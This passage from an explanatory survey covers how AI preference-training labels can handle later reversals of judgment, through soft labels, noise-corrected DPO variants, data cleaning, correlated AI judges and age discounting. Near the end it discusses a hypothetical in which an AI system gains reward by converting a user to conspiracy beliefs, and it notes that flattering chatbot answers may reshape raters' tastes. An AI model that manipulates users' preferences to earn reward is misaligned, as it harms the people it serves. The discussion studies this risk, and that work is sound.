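Even so, the loop is a practical problem for anyone using later verdicts as labels. Acceptance at a conference brings a paper citations. An AI evaluator's praise could do the same by leading AI systems to recommend the paper to more readers, and their citations would then seem to confirm the evaluator's judgment. Qiu and colleagues raise a similar worry about science, where authors and reviewers may both rely on language models. A laboratory result or a trial is a better check than later opinion, because an AI's praise cannot change whether a drug works.

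### Training a model to follow or predict changing values

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project led by the same researcher, proposes training models to learn how values have changed in the past. The team worries that a model trained on today's preferences will reinforce today's moral blind spots, and gives the abolition of slavery as an example of progress that such a model might have slowed.

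The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, mostly in English, and divided it by century. For each of the nine centuries, they trained two versions of Meta's open model Llama 3 to stand in for the people of the time. They gave each model thousands of questions about moral dilemmas, values and views of the world, and summarized its answers as a vector of 19 numbers. They considered two models' values similar if their vectors pointed in similar directions.

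ProgressGym sets three tasks. In the Follow task, a training method receives the preferences of one century after another and must keep its model close to those of the current century. In the Predict task, it receives the same preferences but scores higher if its model is also close to those of later centuries. In the Coevolve task, the model standing in for people also learns from the AI's answers, so each influences the other.

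Some of the methods retrain on each new century's preferences, and others extrapolate from them. If answer B ranks higher under one century's model and answer A ranks higher under the next century's, the preferences are −1 and +1, and a straight line through them gives +3 for the century after. The method therefore trains on the preference for A as if it had appeared three times.

Extrapolation did not clearly help. On the Predict task, retraining on current preferences alone with DPO scored highest, at 31.7 out of 45, and the best extrapolating method with DPO scored 31.3. With RLHF, a more elaborate form of extrapolation scored 29.5, compared with 23.3 for plain retraining, but straight-line extrapolation scored only 5.1 in one version, and some runs left the model unable to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

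The century models are probably the weakest part. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval writing, so the model standing in for the thirteenth century has effectively been exposed to the later verdicts. Its response to a question about God and the king was that in "many monarchies" people consider the king to be appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern textbook than a medieval subject. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models can reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. They also note that extrapolation can't supply new moral concepts, which seem to have driven much of past progress.

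In ProgressGym's Predict and Coevolve tasks, Qiu and colleagues call closeness to later values a "measure of progress". They say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but their scoring rewards agreement with whatever values came later. If people's values had become worse in some century, a method that predicted the decline would have gained points. ProgressGym can test whether a method anticipates later values, but someone still has to argue that those values are better.

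### When a reversal should overrule the first rating

The arguments and experiments suggest that the later consensus is the better judge when it rests on new evidence, is somewhat independent of the first verdict, and has been stable since the change. These conditions don't matter equally in every field.

New evidence is information that the first raters lacked and that bears on the quality they were judging, such as a large trial or a document showing who painted an altarpiece. An authority's decision that cites nothing new does not count. Strong evidence can justify a new label by itself. If a good trial shows that a drug is useless, a dataset builder can change the label without waiting thirty years to see whether doctors stay convinced.

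The weaker the evidence, the more it matters that the later judges reached their verdicts independently. A reversal rarely comes from copying the first verdict, so it is more important to check whether the later judges copied one another. Their agreement counts for more if it comes from different countries, people outside the profession, or people using different methods, and for less if most of them read the same influential essay or asked the same chatbot.

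Stability counts only if people have re-examined the work and could have changed their minds. A painting's reputation can be stable just because nobody has looked at it for a century, and the usual fading of artists' reputations after death is not a considered judgment against them. Volt (2009) asks why some following generation should have the final word on a work of art. No generation does, as Botticelli's fall and recovery show, but the next challenge is less likely to overturn a judgment that has already survived several serious ones. Robson avoids arguments about how long is long enough by choosing examples that have lasted well over a century. People building training sets can't wait that long to judge recent work, so most recent changes of taste will not meet this condition.

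Hume's own essay provides a test case. He thought Addison so obviously better than Bunyan that nobody would take the opposite view seriously, but Robson notes that most modern critics hold that view.

Later critics have had little new evidence. They have been able to compare *The Pilgrim's Progress* with two more centuries of fiction, but they have not discovered a fact about it that Hume could not have known. There is better reason to suspect that Hume's verdict was biased. Bunyan was a tinker and nonconformist preacher with little schooling, while Addison was a government minister whose prose educated people took as a model. Hume's circle may have shared a mistaken idea of what kind of person could write well.

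The later verdict is also partly independent. Modern critics clearly did not get it from Hume, and ordinary people had kept Bunyan's book in print while educated readers looked down on it, though critics have certainly influenced one another since. As for stability, the high opinion of Bunyan is nearly two centuries old. The historian Thomas Macaulay was already ranking Bunyan's imagination with Milton's in the 1830s, although it is harder to say when Bunyan overtook Addison.

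This is enough to overrule Hume's claim that Addison was vastly better than Bunyan, but not enough to justify an equally strong claim for Bunyan. Hume observed that some readers prefer simplicity and others ornament, and that there is no standard for deciding between them. Part of the difference between Bunyan and Addison is a matter of such preferences, so a label that ranks Bunyan higher should express much less certainty than Hume did.

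## How much a rating should count when it may be reversed

Hume ranked Addison above Bunyan, and modern critics rank them the other way. Standard training would treat either ranking as certain. If the goal is to predict the later judgment, training should treat a label as less certain the more likely it is to be reversed. Developers who want to predict what people prefer now can ignore what later raters may think, but they still have to allow for raters' mistakes.

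### The best score gap for a doubtful label

Suppose a jury preferred novel A to novel B, and let q be the probability that critics twenty years later will prefer B. As before, d is A's score minus B's, and p, the logistic function of d, is the probability that the reward model assigns to A. The penalty will be −ln(p) if the later critics prefer A and −ln(1 − p) if they prefer B, so the expected penalty is

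−(1 − q) ln(p) − q ln(1 − p).

The slope of this expression with respect to d is p − (1 − q). While p is below 1 − q, a larger gap lowers the expected penalty, and once p is above 1 − q, a larger gap raises it. The minimum is therefore at p = 1 − q, which gives

d = ln((1 − q) / q).

| Reversal probability q | Best probability for A | Best score gap d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.13 | 0.87 | 1.90 |
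| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The second row uses the share of tested cancer practices that trials reversed as if it were the chance that a single rating will be reversed. When that chance is below 0.50, doubt narrows the best gap, but A should still score higher. Above 0.50, the best gap is negative. At 0.60 it is −0.41, so B should score slightly higher even though the jury chose A.

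A developer can apply this result with a *soft label*, recording the pair as 0.87 for A instead of 1. Training then minimizes the expected penalty above. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) describes the same penalty for DPO, where it is called conservative DPO, or cDPO.

With a plain label, no gap is best, because the penalty −ln(p) keeps falling as d grows. Suppose q is 0.13 and training has pushed the gap to 6 points, which gives A a probability of 99.8 percent. The expected penalty against the later verdict is then 0.78, twice the minimum of 0.39 and worse than the 0.69 from giving both novels the same score.

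### Four treatments of one pair

A developer who doubts a pair can drop it, lower its weight, give it a soft label or flip it. The table compares these treatments for a pair with q = 0.30. The "push" is how strongly the pair raises A's score relative to B's during training, and a negative push lowers it.

| Treatment | Push when p = 0.50 | Push when p = 0.90 | Gap that the pair alone would produce |
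|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plain label | 0.50 | 0.10 | Grows without limit |
| Drop the pair | 0 | 0 | None |
| Lower its weight to 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | Grows without limit |
| Soft label of 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.85 |
| Flip the label | −0.50 | −0.90 | Grows without limit in B's favour |

When the model is undecided, the lower weight and the soft label have the same effect. Their effects differ once it becomes confident. At p = 0.90, the model is surer of A than the evidence justifies. The soft label reduces that confidence, while the lightly weighted pair still increases it, though more slowly.

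The same is true of repeated comparisons. If eight of ten raters chose A, training settles at p = 0.80. Halving the weight of all ten ratings halves the push in both directions, so training still settles at 0.80. Lower weights do help when a doubtful pair conflicts with a more reliable one, because the reliable pair then has more influence. A lightly weighted pair will also have moved the scores less by the time developers stop training, but the model's confidence then depends on how long training lasted, not on q.

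Dropping the pair makes sense when q is close to 0.50 or when both items are too poor to be worth comparing. At q = 0.30, dropping it discards a label that is right seven times in ten. Flipping the label makes sense only when q is above 0.50, and even then a plain flipped label overstates the certainty. At q = 0.60, training on it would push B's lead far beyond 0.41.

One experiment supports correcting labels rather than only lowering their weight. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each pair as a mixture of three possibilities: the label is right, the label is backwards, or the pair is close to a tie. The mixture depends on how strongly the model in training agrees with the label. On four test sets, the full method beat ordinary DPO in 59.0 percent of comparisons on average. A version that only lowered the weight of uncertain pairs won 53.4 percent, and a version that could not reverse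 labels won 51.6 percent. The evidence is limited because the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, a reward model judged the comparisons, and the researchers reported the test sets on which the differences were clearest.

### When acceptances and rejections are wrong at different rates

So far q has been the same whichever way the jury decided, but in peer review it usually isn't. In an invented example, a conference receives 1,000 papers, of which 100 later prove important. Reviewers accept 250, including 50 of the important ones.

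| | Later important | Later unimportant | Share that the later verdict contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (250) | 50 | 200 | 80% |
| Rejected (750) | 50 | 700 | 7% |

The soft label for "important" should be 0.20 for an accepted paper and about 0.07 for a rejected one. The later verdict contradicts a quarter of all the decisions, but a single q of 0.25 would be wrong for both groups.

These reviewers have some skill, since the papers they accepted were three times as likely to become important as the ones they rejected. Most acceptances are wrong only because important papers are rare. A developer who flipped every acceptance because 80 percent of them were wrong would label all 1,000 papers unimportant and lose the information in the reviewers' ratings.

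The same decisions look much more reliable as preference pairs. If one accepted and one rejected paper are drawn at random, and exactly one of them later proves important, the accepted paper is the important one 78 percent of the time, so q for the pair is only 0.22. A dataset builder therefore can't use the reversal probability for single labels as the one for pairs.

An older method starts from the opposite conditional probabilities. In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, asked how often each true class gets the wrong label. Here reviewers rejected 50 percent of the important papers and accepted 22 percent of the unimportant ones. Let r₁ and r₀ be these two rates, and let L₁ and L₀ be the penalties for a model's prediction when the correct answer is "important" and "unimportant". The corrected penalties are

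accepted paper: ((1 − r₀) L₁ − r₁ L₀) / (1 − r₁ − r₀)

rejected paper: ((1 − r₁) L₀ − r₀ L₁) / (1 − r₁ − r₀).

For these reviewers, the formulas give 2.8 L₁ − 1.8 L₀ for each acceptance and 1.8 L₀ − 0.8 L₁ for each rejection. Over 250 acceptances and 750 rejections, these add up to 100 L₁ + 900 L₀, the same as if the developer had known which papers would be important. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the corrected penalty equals the true one on average, provided that the two rates sum to less than 1 and that each label flips independently.

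Soft labels based on group averages also add up to 100 important papers, but they can't show which papers those are. Every paper's target is either 0.20 or 0.07, so a model that fits these targets never gives a paper more than a 20 percent chance of being important, however obvious its merits. A model trained with the corrected penalty can give higher ratings. For example, if papers with a certain kind of result always prove important and reviewers accept a random half of them, the errors cancel and the model learns to rate such papers highly.

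The correction fails when the errors are not random. If reviewers reject every paper on an unfashionable topic, each rejection contributes 1.8 L₀ − 0.8 L₁, which pushes the model towards "unimportant" harder than the uncorrected label would, and without limit. The soft label would leave a 7 percent chance that the paper is important. It is the safer choice for shared errors, which cause most of the reversals that matter here.

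### Corrections for preference pairs

Chowdhury and colleagues adapted the correction to DPO and called the result robust DPO (rDPO). They assume that every pair has the same flip rate ε, the probability that the recorded preference is the reverse of the true one. Their bound on the model's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. At a flip rate of 0.30, the factor is 2.5, so the same guarantee takes about six times as many pairs as with clean data. At 0.45, it takes a hundred times as many. The theory treats the flip rate as known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

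*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) extends the analysis of DPO to two unequal flip rates. It concludes that a pair's reliability depends on the flip rates and the strength of the true preference, so the model's current score gap may not be enough to judge that reliability.

Flip rates can also differ from pair to pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose flipping-aware DPO, which estimates a separate ε for each pair. They suppose that a rater first forms a true preference, and that something external, such as a distraction, then reverses the record with probability ε. The probability that the record favours A is

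(1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p),

and training makes the recorded labels as probable as possible under this formula. A logistic regression estimates ε from the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is to the model, and the model's score gap. Training alternates between updating the regression and updating the language model.

The method multiplies the usual push, 1 − p, by

(1 − 2ε) p / ((1 − 2ε) p + ε).

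With ε = 0.20, a model that gives the label a probability of p = 0.50 gets a push of 0.30 toward it, compared with 0.50 under ordinary DPO. At p = 0.02, the push is only 0.06 instead of 0.98. The new formula therefore gives very little weight to the labels that look most wrong, which affect ordinary DPO most. Above ε = 0.50, the push is away from the label.

At a flip rate of exactly 0.50, the push on both scores is zero, because the record is no better than a coin toss. A soft label of 0.50 instead brings the two scores together. There is good reason to do this when the reversal probability is 0.50, because later critics are then equally likely to prefer either novel.

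Xu and colleagues simulated flips in a public preference dataset and trained a model with one billion parameters. With 40 percent of labels flipped, flipping-aware DPO ranked 71 percent of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 52 percent for ordinary DPO, 54 percent for cDPO and 48 percent for rDPO. The gain was much smaller when the model wrote its own answers. Its answers beat the starting model's 69.8 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for the next best method.

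The simulation's design favoured the new method, because the flips depended on the kind of features that the regression uses. Length may well predict when a tired rater makes a mistake, but there is little reason to think it predicts which novels will lose their reputation. A developer could replace length with features relevant to reversal, such as whether a randomized trial supported a treatment or how divided a jury was. Fitting such a regression would require past cases whose later verdicts are known.

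### Removing suspect labels or flipping them

Many developers clean their data before training instead of changing the penalty. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. The methods flag suspect pairs using a language model, reward models or simple measures of data quality. The most consistent method scores both answers in each pair with six public reward models and removes the pair if most of them score the rejected answer higher. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to answers from the trained models.

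| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the flagged pairs helped on all four datasets, while flipping their labels did worse than no cleaning on three. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged pairs in HelpSteer2 and found many vague prompts that were unlikely to get a good answer, along with some labels that were correct. Flipping can't fix a vague prompt, and it makes a correct label wrong.

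An earlier study had more success with flipping. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same human preferences and averaged their score gaps for each pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average went against the human label. Flipping the labels on the worst 20 percent made those pairs about as useful for training as ordinary ones.

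The derivation above suggests why the results differ. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs and sorted them by score gap. GPT-4's label matched the human label for 16 percent of the pairs with the most negative gaps, 54 percent of those with gaps near zero, and 96 percent of those with the largest gaps. If GPT-4's labels were the target, q would be 0.84, 0.46 and 0.04. Flipping is right for the first group and nearly worthless for the second, so it is useful only when a method picks out labels that are very probably wrong. Wang and colleagues also turned the average gaps directly into soft labels, which avoids having to either keep or flip each label.

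Neither study had labels known to be right or wrong, and Yeh and Li acknowledge that they could not measure how many bad labels each method caught or how many good ones it removed. Reversals add a further difficulty because present-day models detect labels that conflict with present opinion. A panel of critics in 1568 would have agreed with Vasari's low ranking of Veronese, and a cleaning method based on their votes would have deleted any rating that placed him higher. Cho and colleagues similarly warn that their own method can go wrong when the model in training and its starting version share systematic errors.

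### Why agreement does not rule out reversal

The arithmetic of shared error shows how soon extra raters stop helping. Suppose that each rating is the work's later standing plus an error that all raters of the period share and an error particular to the rater. If these parts are independent, the variance of the average of n ratings around the later standing is

shared variance + individual variance / n.

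Suppose the shared variance is 1 and the individual variance is 4. The error variance is then 5 with one rater, 1 + 4/4 = 2 with four, and 1 + 4/100 = 1.04 with a hundred. Going from one rater to four reduces the variance by 3, but adding another 96 reduces it by less than 1, and no number of raters can bring it below 1.

The raters can't see this limit from their own scores. A hundred ratings with an individual variance of 4 have a standard error of 0.2, so a statistician who knew only the scores would report that the average is accurate to within about 0.4 points. The true standard deviation of the error is 1.02, about five times the reported standard error.

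The effect on q is just as large. Suppose raters choose the better of two works 80 percent of the time, except on one pair in ten, where raters throughout the period share a mistake and choose the worse work 80 percent of the time. A single rating has a q of 0.26. Four unanimous ratings lower it to 0.10, but would lower it to 0.015 if each rater had the same 26 percent error rate and their errors were independent. With a hundred raters, 80 of them on the same side, q is still 0.10, because a split of that size is equally likely whether or not they share a mistake. The best score gap therefore stays near ln(9), or 2.2, however many people agree.

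AI evaluators share more of their errors than people do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The nine votes held about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1 percent of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped.

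Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. That comparison favors the human annotators because their majority vote also defined the correct answers, so an error that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

*RoPoLL* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.49 between AI evaluators on two preference datasets. At that correlation, a panel of any size counts for at most about two independent votes. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had produced the reference labels, the correlation was 0.71 and the limit was 1.4 votes. Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. For the most correlated model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

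### Estimating reversal probability from older ratings

Much of the research on noisy labels tries to estimate flip rates from the training data. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) notes that most corrections need these rates, which earlier researchers either assumed or estimated using additional assumptions, clean labels or several labels per item. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes early estimators that use only the noisy labels. *RE-PO* infers the probability that each preference label is correct while the model trains. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that such estimates can be brittle for reward models.

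These methods detect errors through inconsistencies in the labels, but an error that raters share may not produce any. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) fits a reward model on part of the data, estimates the flip rate on held-out comparisons, and tests the estimator by reversing 0, 5, 10 or 20 percent of the labels at random. The flip rate is identifiable only below one half, because a dataset with 80 percent of its labels flipped is indistinguishable from one with 20 percent flipped and the opposite true preferences. If raters throughout a period misjudged a kind of work, most labels for that kind are wrong, and the few correct ones look like errors.

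Estimating q for reversals therefore requires older ratings with known later verdicts. Suppose a dataset builder collects 200 pairs of books that literary juries decided between 1995 and 2004, and finds that critics twenty years later preferred the losing book in 60 of them, which gives an estimate of q = 0.30. If the pairs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for q would run from 0.24 to 0.36, and the best score gap would lie between 0.58 and 1.15.

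The pairs are probably not independent, because a single change in taste can reverse many of them at once. If the correlation between pairs were 0.2, the 200 pairs would give about as much information as five independent ones, and the estimate could easily be wrong by 0.2 in either direction. Twenty pairs from each of ten decades would be far more informative than 200 from one.

When the estimate is this uncertain, a q that is too high usually raises the expected penalty less than one that is too low. Using 0.05 when the true value is 0.30 raises the penalty by 0.32, while using 0.30 when the true value is 0.05 raises it by 0.20.

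Even a precise estimate of how often past ratings were reversed may not apply to new ones. Older ratings that were later re-examined are seldom a representative sample, just as tested treatments are not a representative sample of all treatments. The causes of reversal may also differ. If many old ratings were reversed because scholars discovered who had painted what, their reversal rate is a poor guide to ratings of living painters whose authorship nobody questions.

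The delay is harder to avoid. In 2026, the newest ratings that can be compared with the consensus twenty years later date from 2006. Reviewers may have learned from their predecessors' mistakes since then, which would make the old reversal rate too high for current ratings, or many of them may now consult the same few AI evaluators, which could make it too low.

A partial check is to compare reversals over a shorter period. If, after five years, the later verdict had contradicted 10 percent of ratings from 2001 and 20 percent of ratings from 2021, the old twenty-year figure would probably be too low for new ratings. But reversals may just be happening sooner, and five years of data can't distinguish that from an increase in the total.

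## Giving older ratings less weight

A developer can estimate a reversal probability only from old ratings whose later verdicts are known, and many datasets contain none. *Age discounting* requires only the date of each rating. It gives older ratings less weight in training, on the assumption that recent ratings better reflect what people think now. Son and colleagues turned this idea into a training method for language models called non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO).

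### How the discount works

Each preference pair carries a date t, counted in steps such as weeks or months, and T is the present. An answer's score may change over time, so the probability that raters prefer A to B at time t is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores at t. Son and colleagues do not try to recover the scores for every past date. They fit only the present scores, using all the pairs at once, and multiply each pair's penalty by

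γ^(T − t − 1),

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. A pair from the latest step counts in full. With γ = 0.95, a pair 20 steps old counts 0.95^19, or about 0.38, and a pair 100 steps old counts 0.006. As γ approaches 1, the method turns back into ordinary DPO.

In the earlier example, the first 60 of 100 raters chose A and the last 40 chose B, so ordinary training gave A a probability of 0.60. If the early votes are 20 steps old and the late ones come from the latest step, the 60 early votes count as 22.6, and A's probability falls to 22.6 / (22.6 + 40), or 0.36. The model now favors B, though less strongly than the last 40 raters, who all chose it.

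Giving older votes less weight helps here because the old and new votes conflict. If nobody has revisited an old rating, the discount doesn't make a model properly unsure of it, as a soft label would.

### How far preferences may drift

Son and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified class of models in which a list of d numbers describes people's preferences at each step. They measure how far the list moves from one step to the next, add up these distances, and assume that the total is no more than a known limit, B. Preferences may use up this limit in one jump or in many small moves. The guarantee then holds for

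γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)).

When preferences drift more, γ should be smaller so that older ratings lose weight faster. In the paper's simplest simulation, d is 8 and preferences drift by a total of about 3.1 over 100 steps, so the formula gives a γ of about 0.94. Four times as much drift would lower γ to about 0.87.

The bound on the model's shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for the usual bounds when preferences don't change. The proof also requires some pairs from every step. The known limit on preference change is the hardest condition to meet, because nobody can say in advance how much literary taste will shift in a decade.

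### Experiments with constructed drift

The simplest simulation has 2,000 pairs spread over 100 steps. Preferences stay fixed for the first third, change gradually during the second, and stay fixed again in the last. At step 101, NS-DPO predicted more than 80 percent of preferences correctly for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worst. A sliding window, which drops every pair older than a cutoff, did about as well as NS-DPO if it covered just the last stable period, but it learned more slowly.

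Son and colleagues then trained Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter Meta language model from 2023, on public datasets they had relabelled to create drift.

| Drift | How they created it | NS-DPO compared with ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | One reward model labels the early pairs and another labels the late ones | Up to 20 points more accurate when the change comes late and affects most labels; about equal when it affects 70 percent or fewer |
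| Gradual | Labels move from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | Over 10 points more accurate |
| Gradual | Survey answers move from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion | Above 60 percent accurate, against about 55 percent |
| None | One reward model labels everything | About equal |

Adding the time step to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO made no meaningful difference in the survey experiment.

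All of this drift was artificial, and the test labels always came from the newer source. This made the newest ratings correct by design, so the experiments show that discounting works when its main assumption, that newer ratings are better, is true. For the survey data, Son and colleagues also kept only answers on which the two countries clearly differed. In the sudden shift from helpfulness to safety, they set γ using the date of the change, which a developer with real ratings would seldom know. For a change at step 80, their formula gives a γ of 0.77, so pairs from before the change get less than 1 percent of full weight.

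The result without drift is reassuring, but the weighting has a drawback that the experiment may not show. With γ = 0.95 over 100 steps, the weighted pairs give about as precise an estimate as 39 steps of equally weighted pairs. Losing that much information did no visible harm with 10,000 pairs, but it could do a good deal of harm with a dataset of a few hundred jury decisions.

### Tests on real dated ratings

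Film recommendation provides a more direct test of giving older ratings less weight. *Time-aware Collaborative Filtering with the Piecewise Decay Function* (2010) observed that many recommendation algorithms assumed old ratings lose relevance, although there was no concrete evidence of how this decay happens. Koren's *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009) studied dated ratings from Netflix and found that customers' tastes drift, but discounting older ratings did not help. *Time effects in recommendations* (2009), a blog post on the work, quotes his finding that predictions improved as he made the decay milder.

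A later version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* explains that time windows and decay "lose too many signals" when they discard ratings. Koren instead modelled how ratings change, which let him keep the old ones. For example, the magazine *Communications of the ACM* reported that a typical film's ratings become more favourable as the DVD ages. A model that includes this trend can adjust an early rating upwards and still learn from it.

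Ratings of chatbots also drift, but not in the way NS-DPO assumes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions stayed fixed. Visitors could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 percent, and for the same two models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. In 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but among people who picked an answer, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

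So preference pairs from January 2024 were probably almost as good a guide to August's preferences as pairs from August, and a steep discount would have wasted them. Labels such as "acceptable" became outdated much faster. Chen and colleagues corrected for this without discarding any data by estimating how harsh voters were each month from votes on other unchanged models, then subtracting that estimate. This cut the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The evidence for stable preferences is less complete. A pooled share can hide opposite changes in individual pairs of models, and the stronger model's share did fall in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes.

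People can also change their answers within days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When a case was repeated, participants changed their answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average, and more often for harder cases. For the least consistent group, models trained on one session's answers generally became less accurate on later questions.

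Keswani and colleagues argue that whether to favour recent answers depends on why people changed. About half of the participants were in groups that came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better, or they may have been tired, which would make their later answers worse. Their choices alone don't show which explanation is right. Keswani and colleagues consider reweighting suitable for genuine changes of view, and methods for noisy labels suitable for lapses of attention.

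### Forgetting only what has changed

Newer work on changing preferences still relies heavily on artificial changes. *PREFER* (2026), a system for summarizing product reviews, shifts a simulated reader's interest from one aspect of a product to another. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models keep up with changing preferences in generated conversations that span six months.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) argue in *PEARL* against discounting all older ratings at the same rate. For example, a user who switches from preferring short answers to detailed ones still wants them to be accurate. Their method tracks its errors in predicting each user's ratings. When an error exceeds that user's recent average, the method increases its uncertainty estimates for the features involved and leaves the others unchanged. They tested it on PRISM with preferences they had partly reversed, and it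 beat sliding windows and uniform discounts by 3 to 10 points. With stable preferences, it did about as well as choosing the answer with the highest predicted rating.

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personalized AI, suggests how much useful information a uniform discount on older ratings could lose. Of the 1,554 sustained interests it tracked, 77 percent were ones the persona kept returning to, 13 percent faded and 8 percent were new. An old signal is usually safe to treat as long-term if later behaviour keeps confirming it, but it should lose weight if later behaviour stops supporting it.

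### Recency against survival

The newest rating of a single work usually draws on the most experience, but the newest ratings in a whole dataset mostly concern the newest works, which nobody has had time to re-examine. A rule that favours recent ratings would therefore rely most on the least tested praise, in the very fields where early praise often fades.

A survival rule gives more weight to judgments that later judges have repeatedly upheld. One way to compute it uses a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If later judges have re-examined a work n times and upheld the previous verdict s times, the estimated chance that the next re-examination will uphold the current one is

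(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The table applies both rules to three invented novels as of 2026. The recency score is the sum of a novel's verdicts, with praise positive and dismissal negative, each multiplied by γ = 0.95 for every year since it was given.

| Novel | Critics' verdicts | Recency score | Survival score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Praised in 1926, 1951, 1976 and 2001 | 0.40 (third) | 0.80 (first) |
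| B | Praised in 2025 | 1.00 (first) | 0.50 (second) |
| C | Praised in 1976, dismissed in 2001, praised in 2021 | 0.60 (second) | 0.25 (third) |

Weighting by recency ranks novel A last because most of its praise is old, although it has the steadiest reputation. Its four verdicts together count for less than half as much as one review from last year. The survival rule ranks A first and treats the praise for B as untested. It ranks C last because critics overturned the earlier verdict both times they re-examined the book, although two re-examinations are little evidence.

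A survival score measures how firmly a judgment has held, not how good the work is, so a uniformly despised novel could also score 0.80. The score is more useful for deciding how much to trust a label than for choosing one. It also gives every new work the same 0.50 and counts critics who copied their predecessors as independent judges.

Medicine has the opposite problem. Doctors may reaffirm a treatment in five successive guidelines before a large trial finds that it doesn't work. A survival rule that counts each judgment equally would give the five guidelines more weight than the trial. Weighting by recency works better here, but only because a judgment's date is a partial proxy for the evidence behind it. With γ = 0.95 a year, a guideline from the year before the trial still counts 95 percent as much as one from the year of the trial.

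Giving older ratings less weight works best when the aim is to serve current users and their wishes have really changed, or when the facts have changed, such as the name of a country's president. For works of art and research papers, it is better to start by favoring judgments that have lasted, provided that the later judges looked at the work afresh.

### Whether present preferences deserve priority

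Even if the goal is to serve current users, it is unclear whether their present preferences should count most. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, doubt that present preferences should take priority when an AI system can influence what people want. In one of their examples, Bob would rather his AI system never showed him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would become a believer and want more.

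If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, it loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory and gains 100 for each one after that, so converting him yields a net gain from the third step. If it scores every step by his final preferences, converting him yields a gain immediately. Using his initial preferences protects him in this case, but if he had started as a believer, the system would work to keep him one.

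Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find that each either can encourage undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their most careful proposal permits only behaviour that every version of the person that could arise would prefer to having no system. In Bob's case, that leaves the system nothing to do. Choosing one set of preferences as correct requires a value judgment, because we cannot tell from the scores which influence is legitimate. Bob's scores could equally describe a pupil who dislikes mathematics until a tutor wins him over.

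Son and colleagues accept that NS-DPO favours current preferences over older ones. Their method trains once on a fixed dataset, so it does not itself steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. That danger arises when developers repeatedly release a model, collect ratings and retrain it.

These examples are deliberately simple, and they apply more to some ratings than others. Critics came to prefer Bunyan to Addison without any influence from chatbots. But people who rate chatbots today also use them, and if flattering answers have made them like flattery more, their newest ratings will reflect it. Age discounting would then give the most weight to ratings from the people AI had influenced most, and the least to the earlier ratings that developers could use to detect the change. Developers who discount old ratings in training therefore have good reason to keep an undiscounted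 copy for comparison.

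## Replacing early ratings with later outcomes

Soft labels and age discounts change how much an early rating counts, but the rating stays in the training set. A developer who can wait may instead replace it with an *outcome label*, which is based on something that happened after the first judgment, such as a trial result or a paper's later citations. The wait may be a few minutes for shopping advice or decades for a novel, and longer waits create harder problems.

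### Shopping advice before and after the purchase

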